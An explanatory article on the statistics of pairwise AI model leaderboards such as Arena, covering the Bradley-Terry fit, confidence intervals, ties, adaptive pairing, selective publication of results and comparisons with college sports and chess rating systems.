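# How nonrandom matchups and selective submission bias pairwise rankings of AI models

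## How votes between two models become a ranking

Pairwise rankings of AI models are based on votes between two answers to the same prompt. Each voter reads both answers without knowing which models wrote them and picks the better one. Software turns many thousands of these votes into one score per model and sorts the models by score. Arena is the largest public leaderboard of this kind, and leading AI developers cite it widely.

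The public casts the votes, but the platform and the AI companies decide which two models are compared, how often each model appears, which versions stay in, and which results become public. Any of these decisions can distort the ranking. Whether one does, and by how much, depends on how votes are converted into scores.

### One vote, from prompt to leaderboard

Arena grew out of a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research collective behind it, began collecting votes in April 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. The first leaderboard, published on 3 May in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked Vicuna-13B, a small open model, first with 1169 points. In September 2024 the project moved to its own website, as LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported, and became LMArena. The team made it a company in April 2025 and shortened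 the name to Arena on 28 January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users. Papers from before 2026 use one of the two older names.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, describes how a single comparison works. The user types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The user can vote for one of them, keep chatting with both until a winner emerges, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, and the site draws a new pair of models after every vote. Since May 2026, Arena has also turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into anonymous comparisons, and votes from these count too.

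Arena filters votes before calculating scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter for heavily repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and another for conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name, which removes less than 4%. A third filter, from September 2025, drops users whose voting looks arbitrary. A new model enters the public list once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's list (2026) with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the next model and 34 ahead of the fifteenth.

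### The Bradley-Terry model

The calculation rests on a formula that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace its use through psychology, voting and sport. Each competitor i has a single positive strength γᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is its share of the two strengths together:

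P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A competitor with three times the strength of its opponent therefore wins three times out of four. Leaderboards report the strength on a logarithmic scale. If s stands for the score, the same formula reads

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/400))

Nobody observes the strengths. The software has to work back to them from the votes, and it does so by maximum likelihood: it looks for the scores under which the votes that people cast would have been most probable. Let wᵢⱼ be the number of votes in which i beat j, nᵢⱼ the total number of votes between the two, and pᵢⱼ the probability from the formula. The logarithm of the likelihood is then a sum over all pairs of models:

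log L = Σ ( wᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ log pⱼᵢ )

Now raise the score of model i by a small amount. Every win over j makes log L larger, in proportion to 1 − pᵢⱼ, and every loss to j makes it smaller, in proportion to pᵢⱼ. At the best score the gains and losses cancel. Adding them up over all opponents, and using the fact that wins and losses together make nᵢⱼ, leaves a short equation for each model:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

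The left side is the number of wins model i collected, and the right side is the number the formula predicts for it against the opponents it met. The fitted scores make the two sides equal for every model. The equations have to be solved together because each model's expected wins depend on the other models' scores.

Once a model's list of opponents is fixed, only its total number of wins matters. A win over the strongest opponent adds exactly as much as a win over the weakest, which surprises people who know chess ratings. The difficulty of the opponents enters only on the right-hand side of the equation, through the model's schedule, which records which models it met and how often. Since July 2025, Arena has also weighted each vote, with lower weights for pairs that meet often, so both sides of the equation become weighted sums.

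Arena first computed its scores with the Elo system, which updates two ratings after each game. If a model's expected result was E and its actual result S, its rating moves by K(S − E). *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces the platform's code with K set to 4, so a win between equally rated models moved each rating by 2 points. Elo ratings depend on the order in which votes arrive, and recent votes count for more than old ones. This suits a chess player who improves over the years better than a model that stays the same. In December 2023 the platform switched to the Bradley-Terry fit, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) gave more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals as the reasons. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) state in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the running Elo score never converges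 to the true strengths, while the Bradley-Terry fit to all votes at once does, provided that true strengths exist.

### The scale, and what happens to ties

The number 400 comes from Elo. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and smaller gaps translate as follows.

| Gap in points | Expected share of wins for the higher model |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 34 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

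The first two rows are the gaps between the top model on Arena's list in November 2026 and the models in second and fifteenth place. The leading model should beat the runner-up in about 51 votes out of 100, and the fifteenth-place model in about 55. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every score would change none of them. The platform therefore has to set the scale at an arbitrary point, and a score such as 1,527 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

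The formula doesn't cover votes without a winner. The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a public set of 128,287 Arena comparisons, codes outcomes as 0, 0.5 and 1. Evalica, an open-source ranking package, also counts ties this way by default.

Counting a tie as half a win pulls every model's share of wins towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between models. Arena also offers a version of its leaderboard without ties. In November 2026, leaving out ties cut the top model's votes from 4,273 to 3,309, so 23% of its votes were ties. Its score rose from 1526 to 1550, and its lead over one of Google's smaller models grew from 29 points to 36. An Anthropic model moved up from eleventh place to ninth.

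Statisticians have had better ways to handle ties than counting each as half a win since the 1960s. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, both of which Fang and colleagues cover, give ties their own probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticises the standard method for not accounting for ties, which are common in human judgements of chatbots. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question what a draw means. The half-win is a tolerable simplification for the ranking problems that follow, although the width of the scale partly depends on it.

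### Why the fit has to adjust for opponents

A plain table of win rates would be simpler than all this, and it would be fair if every model faced the same opposition. Suppose it does not. Model A wins 60% of its votes against an opponent with 1300 points, and model B wins 75% against an opponent with 1100. By win rate B is well ahead. To get the scores, turn the formula around:

score = opponent's score + 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses)

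This gives A a rating of 1300 + 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 1370, and B a rating of 1100 + 400 × log₁₀(75/25), or about 1291. A is rated about 80 points higher, so the formula predicts that it would win 61% of votes against B.

| | Against the 1300-point opponent | Against the 1100-point opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% (observed) | 83% (predicted) | 1370 |
| Model B | 49% (predicted) | 75% (observed) | 1291 |

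Half of the results in the table are predictions. A never met the weaker opponent and B never met the stronger one, so the claim that A is better depends on the formula predicting those results correctly. A real leaderboard with 427 models has 90,951 possible pairs, many of which have rarely or never been matched. Adjusting for opponents makes it possible to rank all the models together, but it is also the step where a wrong formula would distort the ranking.

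### How precise a score is

Even a perfect formula leaves the luck of the draw. Take a model that has received n votes against opponents whose scores are known exactly, and let p be its true probability of winning. Its observed share of wins will scatter around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), as with any poll. The score depends on that share through the logarithm of the odds. Near p, a small change in the share moves the score by 400/ln 10, or 173.7, divided by p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

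standard error of the score = 173.7 / √(n p(1 − p))

For evenly matched opponents p is one half, the square root becomes half of √n, and the result is

standard error ≈ 347 / √n

With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, and with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, it is about 11. Halving the error takes four times as many votes. Votes in lopsided matches give less information. When one model wins 90% of the time, the constant in the standard error formula rises from 347 to 579, so each vote gives only a little more than a third as much information as a vote between equally strong models. This is one reason the founding paper's sampling concentrated votes on models of similar strength.

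The formula is rough because the opponents' scores are also estimates, but its results are close to what Arena publishes. The platform's software, which LMArena released as an open-source package called Arena-Rank, can compute 95% confidence intervals, which extend about 1.96 standard errors to either side. In a snapshot of Arena's table from November 2026, a model with 4,273 votes had a published interval of ±10 points, and the formula gives ±10.4. The published and calculated intervals were ±5 and ±4.7 for a model with 20,779 votes, ±3 and ±2.3 for one with 84,375, and ±21 and ±24 for one with only 819. Uncertainty in the opponents' scores and the weighting of votes widen the published intervals. Ties narrow them, because a tie counts as half a win and so varies less than a win or a loss.

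Because each score has an interval, each model's rank is uncertain too. Arena prints a range of ranks next to each model and calls it the rank spread. A more general name is the rank set, meaning the ranks consistent with the data. A model's best rank in the set is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the lower end of its own. In the November snapshot, the models in 23rd and 24th place had the same rounded score, 1485. The 23rd-place model, from OpenAI, had 43,925 votes and a rank set from 13 to 34, while the 24th-place model, from Moonshot, had 3,995 votes and a rank set from 9 to 50.

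### What a valid ranking needs

The intervals account only for random sampling error. Four other conditions must also hold for readers to be interpreting the scores correctly.

First, each model must have a single strength that is the same against every opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Human preferences need not follow this rule. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the extreme case, in which no set of scores can reproduce the results. Statisticians call it misspecification when no set of scores makes the formula fit the true probabilities.

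Conditions also have to stay the same while the votes come in. Votes from 2024 and 2026 enter the same equation, as if similar people had asked similar questions. Arena's new stream of votes from ordinary chats violated this condition in May 2026, because its prompts are longer, harder and more often about programming. The votes also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both tendencies by adding terms to the formula, much as a football statistician adds a term for home advantage.

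The comparison graph, which links every two models that have met, must be connected. If two groups of models have no votes between them, adding 100 points to every score in one group leaves the predicted probabilities within each group unchanged, so the votes contain no information on how the groups compare. A connected graph is necessary but not sufficient. A model that has won all its votes has no finite score, because its expected wins fall short of its actual wins however high its score goes. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that for every way of dividing the models into two groups, some model in each group must have beaten one in the other. A tie also meets this requirement because it counts as half a win for each model. With millions of votes, the main leaderboard is unlikely to split completely, but removing models can leave fewer votes connecting the rest.

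The last requirement is that models must not be chosen for the list based on their measured scores. If a company tests several versions of a model and publishes the one that scored highest, the published score partly reflects luck.

### Bias and imprecision

A model's score can be imprecise or biased, and the two problems need different remedies. Imprecision is random variation, so repeating the vote with new voters would move the score a few points up or down. It shrinks as votes accumulate. Bias is an error in one direction that remains however many votes are collected. If a model always appeared on the left, for example, that position might add 20 points to its score. After 3,000 votes, the score would have a standard error of 6 points, and the bias would be hard to notice. After 300,000 votes, the standard error would be 0.6 points, but the narrow confidence interval would be centered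 on a score 20 points too high.

Calling a score biased requires stating what it should have been. The natural standard is a target ranking, which the method would reach with unlimited votes under a stated mix of pairs and prompts. Chiang and colleagues chose a mix in which every pair of models counts equally. Their confidence intervals remain valid for that target even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, but in that case a different mix could have a different target.

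An uneven schedule does not by itself bias a model's score, provided that the formula is right and nobody picked the opponents with the results in mind. Suppose model A, with its 1370 points, gets 10,000 votes. If they all come from matchups with the 1300-point opponent, it wins about 60% and its estimated score is 1370, with a standard error of 3.5. If they all come from matchups with the 1100-point opponent, it wins about 83% and its estimated score is again 1370, but less precise, with a standard error of 4.6. Any mixture of the two opponents also gives 1370, because the expected wins on the right-hand side of the equation change with the schedule.

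## What uneven schedules do to sports rankings

In a round robin, every team meets every other team equally often, so the share of games won is a fair basis for ranking. College football in the United States has too many teams for that. *Colley’s Bias Free College Football Ranking Method* counted 117 teams in the top division, each playing about 11 games, while a full round robin would take 6,786 games. By 2011 there were 120 teams, and *Robust Rankings for College Football* (Burer, 2011) reported that a 12-game season covered only 720 of 7,140 possible pairings. Most games also take place within conferences, groups of teams that mainly play each other, so few results connect one group with another.

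Sports statisticians call the quality of a team's opponents its strength of schedule. Correcting win percentages for it is circular, because the only evidence of an opponent's quality is its own results against other opponents.

### Four corrections

The simplest correction cuts the circle short after two steps. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs most US college sport, used the Ratings Percentage Index (RPI) from 1981 to 2018 to help select teams for its men's basketball tournament:

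RPI = 0.25 × WP + 0.50 × OWP + 0.25 × OOWP

WP is the team's own win percentage. OWP is the average win percentage of its opponents, excluding their games against the team, and OOWP is the average for the opponents' opponents. So three quarters of the index comes from the schedule.

A win can lower a team's RPI. A team with 8 wins from 10 games, whose opponents average 0.600 and whose opponents' opponents average 0.500, has an RPI of 0.625. If it then beats a team that has lost all its other games, its own winning percentage rises, but its opponents' average falls by more, and with OOWP unchanged its RPI drops to 0.602. If it had instead lost to a team that had won all its other games, its RPI would have stayed at 0.625. College hockey used slightly different weights and had the same problem, so the hockey site USCHO publishes RPI figures adjusted to remove the penalty for beating a weak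 opponent.

That adjustment doesn't help when a whole conference is weak. Its teams beat each other about half the time, so they look average, and so do their opponents. *Ranking Systems for College hockey* cites Quinnipiac, the regular-season champion of one such conference, as a team whose schedule the RPI overrated.

Colley's method follows the circle all the way round. It starts from a rule of the mathematician Laplace, which gives a team with w wins in n games the rating (1 + w)/(2 + n). A team that has not played yet stands at ½, and one win brings it to ⅔ rather than 100%. The rule treats every opponent as average. Putting in the opponents' actual ratings gives one equation for each team i:

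(2 + nᵢ) rᵢ − Σⱼ nᵢⱼ rⱼ = 1 + (wᵢ − lᵢ)/2

Here r is the rating, w and l are wins and losses, nᵢ is the number of games team i has played, and nᵢⱼ is the number it has played against team j. A computer solves all the equations together. After a single game, the winner is rated ⅝ and the loser ⅜. These ratings are closer together than under Laplace's rule because the winner has only beaten a team that now counts as below average. The Bowl Championship Series (BCS), which from 1998 decided which two teams played for the national football title, included this method among its six computer rankings.

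A third method comes from Keener (1993), in *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem and the Ranking of Football Teams*. In its simplest version, a win earns the opponent's rating, a loss earns nothing, and a team's own rating is proportional to its average earnings per game:

λ rᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ

Mathematicians call such a set of ratings an eigenvector of the table of results, and λ is the constant that makes the equations consistent. Exactly one set of positive ratings solves them, up to scale, as long as every group of teams has lost at least once to a team outside it, which is also Ford's condition for the Bradley-Terry fit. A winless team has a rating of zero, so beating it is worse than not playing it. Keener also found that strong teams with weak schedules could not rise far, while teams with losing records often appeared in the top 25. These problems led to a version that caps how much a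 team can gain from one game, and in which a big win over a poor team also helps.

US college hockey has a Bradley-Terry rating as well, known as KRACH, for Ken's Ratings for American College Hockey. Whelan and Wodon (2020), in *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model*, describe it for a competition of 60 teams that play 30 to 40 games each, mostly within six conferences. The fit is the one that chatbot leaderboards use. Dividing its equation for wins by the matching equation for losses gives a form that shows the schedule separately:

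Kᵢ = (wᵢ / lᵢ) × (weighted average of the opponents' ratings Kⱼ)

Each opponent's weight is nᵢⱼ/(Kᵢ + Kⱼ). A team's rating is therefore its win-loss ratio times its strength of schedule, as *KRACH Ratings for D1 College Hockey (2013-2014)* explains to fans. Whelan and Wodon show that adding a few fictitious games against an average team, half won and half lost, keeps an unbeaten team's rating finite, and the 1 and the 2 in Laplace's rule have the same effect. USCHO granted that KRACH would improve on the RPI but objected that KRACH did not account for home-ice advantage.

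### One league, four rankings

A small invented league shows how far these methods can disagree. Three pairs of teams play 20 games each. North beats East 12–8 and South 19–1, and West beats South 18–2. East plays only North, and West plays only South.

| Team | Record | Win percentage | Colley | Keener (North = 1) | KRACH (South = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 31–9 | 77.5% | 0.644 | 1.00 | 19.0 |
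| East | 8–12 | 40% | 0.540 | 1.08 | 12.7 |
| West | 18–2 | 90% | 0.603 | 0.24 | 9.0 |
| South | 3–37 | 7.5% | 0.213 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The four columns give four different orders. West leads on win percentage, and North leads under both Colley and KRACH, which disagree about second place. Keener's method puts East first, although East has a losing record and lost its series with North. East earned 0.40 per game from its eight wins over North. North averaged 0.37 because half its games were against South, and even a win over South earns almost nothing. The RPI can't be calculated for North because the formula leaves out opponents' games against North, and East, one of North's two opponents, played no other games.

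Colley and KRACH disagree because they combine results differently along the chain of fixtures, which runs from East through North and South to West. KRACH uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which multiplies odds. East's odds of beating North are 8 to 12 and North's odds of beating South are 19 to 1, so East's odds of beating South are 12.7 to 1, better than West's 9 to 1. Colley's equations, apart from a small pull towards ½, add differences in win percentage instead. East is 10 percentage points below an even record against North, and North is 45 points above one against South, so East is placed 35 points above South, while West is placed 40 points above South.

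The two methods would still give different results after more games with the same proportions. One treats going from a 90% to a 95% win rate as a small step of five percentage points, and the other treats it as a large step that roughly doubles the odds. Only games between East and West could show which is right. KRACH predicts that East would win 58% of them.

### When other teams' games change the order

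In all these corrections, a team's rating depends on games it did not play. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2016) proves that correcting for the schedule makes this dependence unavoidable. It shows that no ranking method can meet two reasonable-sounding requirements in every tournament. Independence of irrelevant matches requires that the order of two teams not depend on a game between two others. Self-consistency requires a team to rank above another if it has equal results against stronger opponents, or better results against equally strong ones, with opponents' strength measured by the method's own ratings.

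A four-player example shows the conflict. Ann draws with Bob and Dee, Bob draws with Cal, and Dee beats Cal in the only decisive game.

Ann drew with Bob and Dee, while Cal drew with Bob and lost to Dee. Ann did better than Cal against the same opponents, so self-consistency ranks her above Cal. Dee ranks above Bob for the same reason, since both played Ann and Cal and Dee did better. Ann must also rank above Bob, although each has two draws. If Bob were level with Ann or higher, Ann's opponents, Bob and Dee, would be stronger than Bob's opponents, Ann and Cal. Equal results against stronger opponents would then put Ann ahead, which is a contradiction. If Cal had beaten Dee instead, the same argument with the names swapped would put Bob above Ann, although neither of them played in that game. In a Bradley-Terry fit that counts draws as half-wins, this change moves Ann from 103 points above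 Bob to 103 points below.

Everyone in this tournament plays two games, so giving all players the same number of games does not remove the conflict. A full round robin does, because simple totals then meet both requirements. On an incomplete schedule, ranking by wins minus losses ignores irrelevant matches but fails self-consistency. The least squares method and a family called generalised row sums are self-consistent but let irrelevant matches affect the ranking. Colley's ratings belong to that family once shifted and rescaled. The Bradley-Terry fit is also self-consistent, because it matches each team's expected wins to its actual wins. A team with results at least as good as another's against opponents at least as strong must therefore be rated at least as high. Csató considers self-consistency harder to dispute than the other requirement, which favours the methods that take irrelevant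 matches into account.

Csató's *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (2017) shows that a self-consistent method can rank one player above another in each half of a season but below them over the whole season, which violates another natural requirement for rankings.

Burer measured how much remote games affect rankings under Colley's method, using the football seasons from 2006 to 2011. Burer reversed one result at a time between two teams that had each won fewer than 30% of their games, then added up the changes in rank among the top 25. Often no top-25 team moved, but the total averaged 5.1 places and was as high as 20. The largest total came from reversing Marshall's 2007 win over Rice, which swapped the top two teams, Virginia Tech and LSU, and dropped West Virginia from seventh to eleventh.

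Something similar happened by accident in 2010, when Colley's data left out one game between two lower-division teams, Appalachian State and Western Illinois. The omission put LSU above Boise State in his final rankings and, because the two were so close, in the official BCS standings as well.

### Swiss-system tournaments

Chess organisers often have too many players for a round robin and too few rounds for random pairing to even out the schedules. Since the 1890s they have usually used the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar points so far and never pairs the same two players twice, so the schedule depends on the results. Csató and Sziklai (2026), in *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, simulated team tournaments of 3 to 12 rounds, 40,000 times for each setting, and found that the final ranking came closer to the true order of strength with every added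 round. An earlier simulation study they cite found that the Swiss system offered the best trade-off between accuracy and number of matches among the popular formats.

The final table still ranks players by points and uses their opponents' results only to break ties. Csató's *On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament* (2015) notes that a player with weaker opponents can reach the same total more easily. Someone who loses in the first round and then beats players from the weaker half of the field may finish level with someone who played the leaders throughout. Organisers tolerate this because it rarely affects who wins.

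The rule for pairing players who have equal points also affects the accuracy of the final ranking. Führlich, Cseh and Lenzner (2021) simulated several such rules in *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments*. The Burstein rule, which pairs the highest-rated player in the group with the lowest-rated, gave the most accurate rankings. The Monrad rule, which pairs neighbours in rating, gave the least accurate and did worse than random pairing within the group. Führlich and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the gap in strength between opponents.

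The scoring method probably explains this finding, which seems to conflict with the rule that even matches give the most information about a Bradley-Terry score. When neighbours play each other, competitors take points from others of similar strength, and a table of raw points doesn't correct for that. A Bradley-Terry fit does, so the finding is not a reason to avoid pairing similar models on a leaderboard that uses one.

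A chess schedule also assigns colours. When the number of rounds is odd, some players have the white pieces, and so the first move, once more than others. Csató and Krumer (2024), in *Swiss-system chess tournaments and unfairness*, looked at 28 leading Swiss-system tournaments with an odd number of rounds and found that players with an extra white game scored significantly more points. In the four Grand Swiss tournaments, the gap was worth more than a draw.

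### Choosing opponents for the rating

College teams choose part of their schedule, and they adapted to the formulas used to rank them. Basketball teams from the major conferences could pick many of their non-conference opponents. Some smaller conferences responded by requiring their members to schedule teams from the top half of the RPI. The Missouri Valley Conference did this and became one of the highest-rated conferences in the RPI, even though very few of its teams appeared in the national top-25 polls. In football, ranking methods that used the margin of victory gave teams a reason to run up the score against weak opponents. Colley reports that by 2001 the BCS had told its computer rankers to ignore the margin or cap it at 21 points.

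The NCAA repeatedly changed the RPI formula, and USCHO wrote that it had "pulled and twisted and tugged on the RPI formula" in search of better results. Hockey's selection system, the Pairwise, compared teams two at a time on several criteria, including the RPI. The NCAA Power Index replaced the Pairwise in the 2025–26 season, according to the NCAA's *Division I Men’s Ice Hockey Institutes NPI for Championship Selections* (2025).

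Chess ratings can become inflated when a group of players hardly ever plays anyone else. Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in Virginia, played thousands of rated games, nearly all against fellow inmates. In the mid-1990s his US rating passed 2700, among the highest in the country. Elo games mostly move points from one player to another, so ratings in a closed pool need a source of new points to keep rising, and newcomers supply them. A newcomer's first rating depends on his opponents' ratings. If those are too high, he starts too high and then loses the surplus to the strongest player. The pool plays too few outside games to bring its ratings back down. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same games would at least reveal the problem, because the interval for the gap between the pool and outside players would be very wide.

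In 2022, the international chess federation, FIDE, suspended Sergey Karjakin, which opened a place in the Candidates Tournament, the event that selects the challenger for the world chess title. The place was for the highest-rated player who had not yet qualified. Ding Liren had the rating but had played only 4 of the 30 games that the rules required. The Chinese federation organised events at short notice, Ding played the missing games within weeks, and FIDE accepted them.

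In December 2023 Alireza Firouzja needed a few more rating points to overtake Wesley So for the rating spot in the 2024 Candidates Tournament. Organisers in Chartres arranged matches for him against lower-rated grandmasters, but FIDE declined to count them. Firouzja then entered an open tournament in Rouen, won all seven games and qualified. For the next cycle, FIDE used players' average rating over six months instead of their rating on a single date.

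If the ratings and the formula are right, an Elo player gains nothing on average from playing any opponent, including a weak one. Arranged games can raise a player's rating if the opponents are overrated or the formula underestimates how well favourites do. They also help a player who can stop as soon as lucky results push the rating past the target, though averaging the rating over six months makes that harder.

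### From teams to models

Model leaderboards avoid some of the difficulties of sports rankings. A fixed version of a model does not tire, travel or need rest between votes. In sport, these conditions can persistently distort ratings. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, simulated competitions in which one side of each pair had a built-in advantage. The error of the plain Bradley-Terry ratings did not shrink as the number of competitors grew, while a version with a term for the advantage was much more accurate. A chatbot platform can assign sides at random so that voters' preference for the left-hand answer does not favour any one model.

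Votes are also much easier to collect than football results. One missing result is unlikely to affect the ranking of models with thousands of votes each, but the logic of the impossibility theorem still applies to large batches of results. A change in two models' results against each other can alter the order of two other models that share opponents with them.

Arena's organiser has more control over pairings than organisers in most sports. A college team can arrange a game against a convenient opponent, but AI companies have no say in individual pairings on Arena. They do choose which models to enter and which results to publish. A company that tests an unreleased model under a code name can keep a poor result to itself, which a chess player cannot do after losing a rated game.

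## Pairing by earlier results, and when missing comparisons can be ignored

Swiss-system tournaments pair players by their results so far, and a leaderboard platform can pair models by earlier votes, so some comparisons never happen because of how others turned out. Other results are missing because some users read both answers without voting and some companies withhold results. Statisticians treat all of these as missing data. Whether the gaps distort the scores depends mainly on why the results are missing, and much less on how many are missing.

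### Three kinds of missing data

The statistician Donald Rubin published the usual classification of missing data in 1976. Results are missing completely at random when the chance that one is missing does not depend on any result, seen or unseen. Pairing models by lottery meets this condition, even if the lottery favours some models, as long as nobody sets the odds based on the votes.

Results are missing at random when the chance that a result is missing depends only on recorded data. The name is confusing because a pairing rule can meet this condition without involving any chance. For example, a platform might stop matching two models once one of them has won 90 of their first 100 votes. The later votes are missing because of the first 100, which are on record.

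Results are missing not at random when the chance that they are missing depends on the unseen results themselves. This happens, for example, when a company keeps a score private because it was poor.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, state when a model leaderboard can treat missing comparisons as missing at random. For any given prompt and pair of models, the comparisons that received a vote must have the same preference probabilities as those that did not. Frauen and colleagues also assume positivity, meaning that every pair has some chance of receiving a vote on every kind of prompt. Without positivity, some combinations of pair and prompt type have no votes, and their preference probabilities can only be estimated with a formula.

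### Why the fit can ignore the pairing rule

Each vote involves two steps: the platform picks a pair, and then a user picks a winner. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of all these steps:

P(record) = Π P(pair shown | earlier votes) × P(winner | pair shown)

The models' scores appear only in the second factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(record) = (terms from the pairing rule) + Σ ( wᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ log pⱼᵢ )

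The sum on the right is the log-likelihood that the Bradley-Terry fit maximises. The terms from the pairing rule do not depend on the scores, so they do not affect which scores maximise the likelihood. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, derive this factorisation for school assessment and conclude that the same votes give the same estimates under random and adaptive pairing. Rubin called a missing-data process of this kind ignorable, meaning that the analyst can estimate the scores without knowing the pairing rule.

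The estimates also approach the true scores as votes accumulate. At the true scores, the formula gives the right probability for each vote, whatever earlier results led the platform to choose that pair. The difference between a model's actual and expected wins is therefore zero on average at every vote. After n votes, the total difference is on the order of √n, while the information about the scores grows in proportion to n, so the errors in the scores shrink towards zero.

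This argument assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is correct. If the formula is wrong, the target ranking depends on the mix of opponents, which the pairing rule changes. The argument also assumes that the result of a vote depends only on which two models met, not on why they met. A platform that sent its hardest programming prompts to pairs of leading models would break this assumption unless the fit took the prompts into account. Finally, the fit must use every vote, including those that led the platform to drop a pair.

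Every model must also keep receiving votes. If a platform stops showing a model after a bad start, the error in that model's score does not shrink, however many votes the others collect. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, prove convergence under adaptive pairing for a Bayesian version of the fit, which starts from a prior guess about the scores. They meet the proof's conditions by choosing some pairs at random. LMSYS set similar conditions for the confidence intervals around its estimated win rates. The probability of showing any pair must stay above some fixed positive level and must eventually approach a fixed value.

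### Why withheld results are different

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of winning each vote against an equally rated opponent. Its developer collects votes in batches of 100 and publishes a batch only if the model won at least 50 of them. The published batches average 53.7% wins, which makes its rating about 26 points too high. Publishing more batches under the same rule would not correct the error.

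The likelihood shows where the argument for ignoring the selection breaks down. The probability of seeing w wins in a published batch is

P(w wins | published) = P(w wins) / P(at least 50 wins)

A stronger model reaches 50 wins more often, so the denominator depends on the strength being estimated. The standard fit leaves the denominator out, so the absence of bad batches inflates the model's estimated strength. Someone who knew the developer's rule could put the denominator back and recover the true 50%, but no one can work out the rule from the published votes alone.

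If a developer publishes every batch but stops testing after a bad one, the decision to stop depends on a published result, so the later batches are missing at random.

### Users who leave without voting

A result is also missing when a user leaves without voting, usually for an unknown reason. Some users leave because they are interrupted, which makes the scores less precise but does not bias them. Others leave because of the kind of question they asked. If people with long programming questions seldom vote, the scores give programming less weight than its share of actual use. The platform has the prompts, so it can correct for this by giving more weight to the programming votes.

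Missing comparisons are harder to handle when users leave because of the answers. Someone satisfied with a good answer might copy it and close the page without voting, while someone annoyed by a bad answer might vote against it or give up.

A short calculation shows how such habits would enter the scores. Let vᵢ be the share of users who preferred model i's answer and went on to vote. If this share depends only on the preferred model, the odds in the recorded votes become

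odds of i over j = (γᵢ vᵢ) / (γⱼ vⱼ)

Each model's score moves by 400 × log₁₀ vᵢ, where vᵢ is the share of users preferring model i who vote. Suppose users prefer model A to model B in 60% of comparisons, which is a gap of 70 points. If 80% of the users who prefer A vote but only 60% of those who prefer B do, A wins two thirds of the recorded votes and the measured gap grows to 120 points, an error of 50 points that more votes would not reduce.

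Checking how well the Bradley-Terry formula fits would not reveal the problem either. The distorted odds still follow the formula exactly, with γᵢvᵢ in place of γᵢ, so the fit looks perfect even though the scores are wrong. To detect the error, a platform would need to record the abandoned comparisons and have a random sample of them judged.

The order of the models changes little if users are equally likely to leave without voting whichever model they prefer. If users leave mainly because the two answers are equally good, the platform loses votes that would have been ties, and the gaps between scores widen, as they do on Arena's leaderboard when ties are excluded.

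### The bias that remains in small samples

A consistent estimator converges to the true value as the number of votes grows without limit, but adaptive pairing can still bias its estimates when there are few votes, even if every assumption holds.

In the smallest example, a model with a true win rate of 50% gets one vote, and it gets a second only if it wins the first.

| What happens | Probability | Recorded win rate |
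|---|---|---|
| Loss, no second vote | 1/2 | 0% |
| Win, then loss | 1/4 | 50% |
| Win, then win | 1/4 | 100% |

The expected win rate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 37.5%. A model that starts with a loss keeps its 0%, while one that starts with a win gets another vote, which tends to pull its average back towards 50%. The votes themselves are unbiased, since a thousand such models would collect about 1,500 votes and win about 750 of them, or half. The bias arises because each model's average counts equally, whether it comes from one vote or two.

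In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this result for an experimenter who repeatedly chooses which of several options to try next, as in a clinical trial that moves patients towards the more promising treatments. They assume that if the experimenter would try an option again after a low average, they would also try it again after a higher one. They also assume that an option the experimenter passes over has no influence on which of the others they choose. Under these conditions, after any fixed number of rounds, the expected average of every option is at or below its true value, and equals it only if the number of times the option is tried does not depend on its own results.

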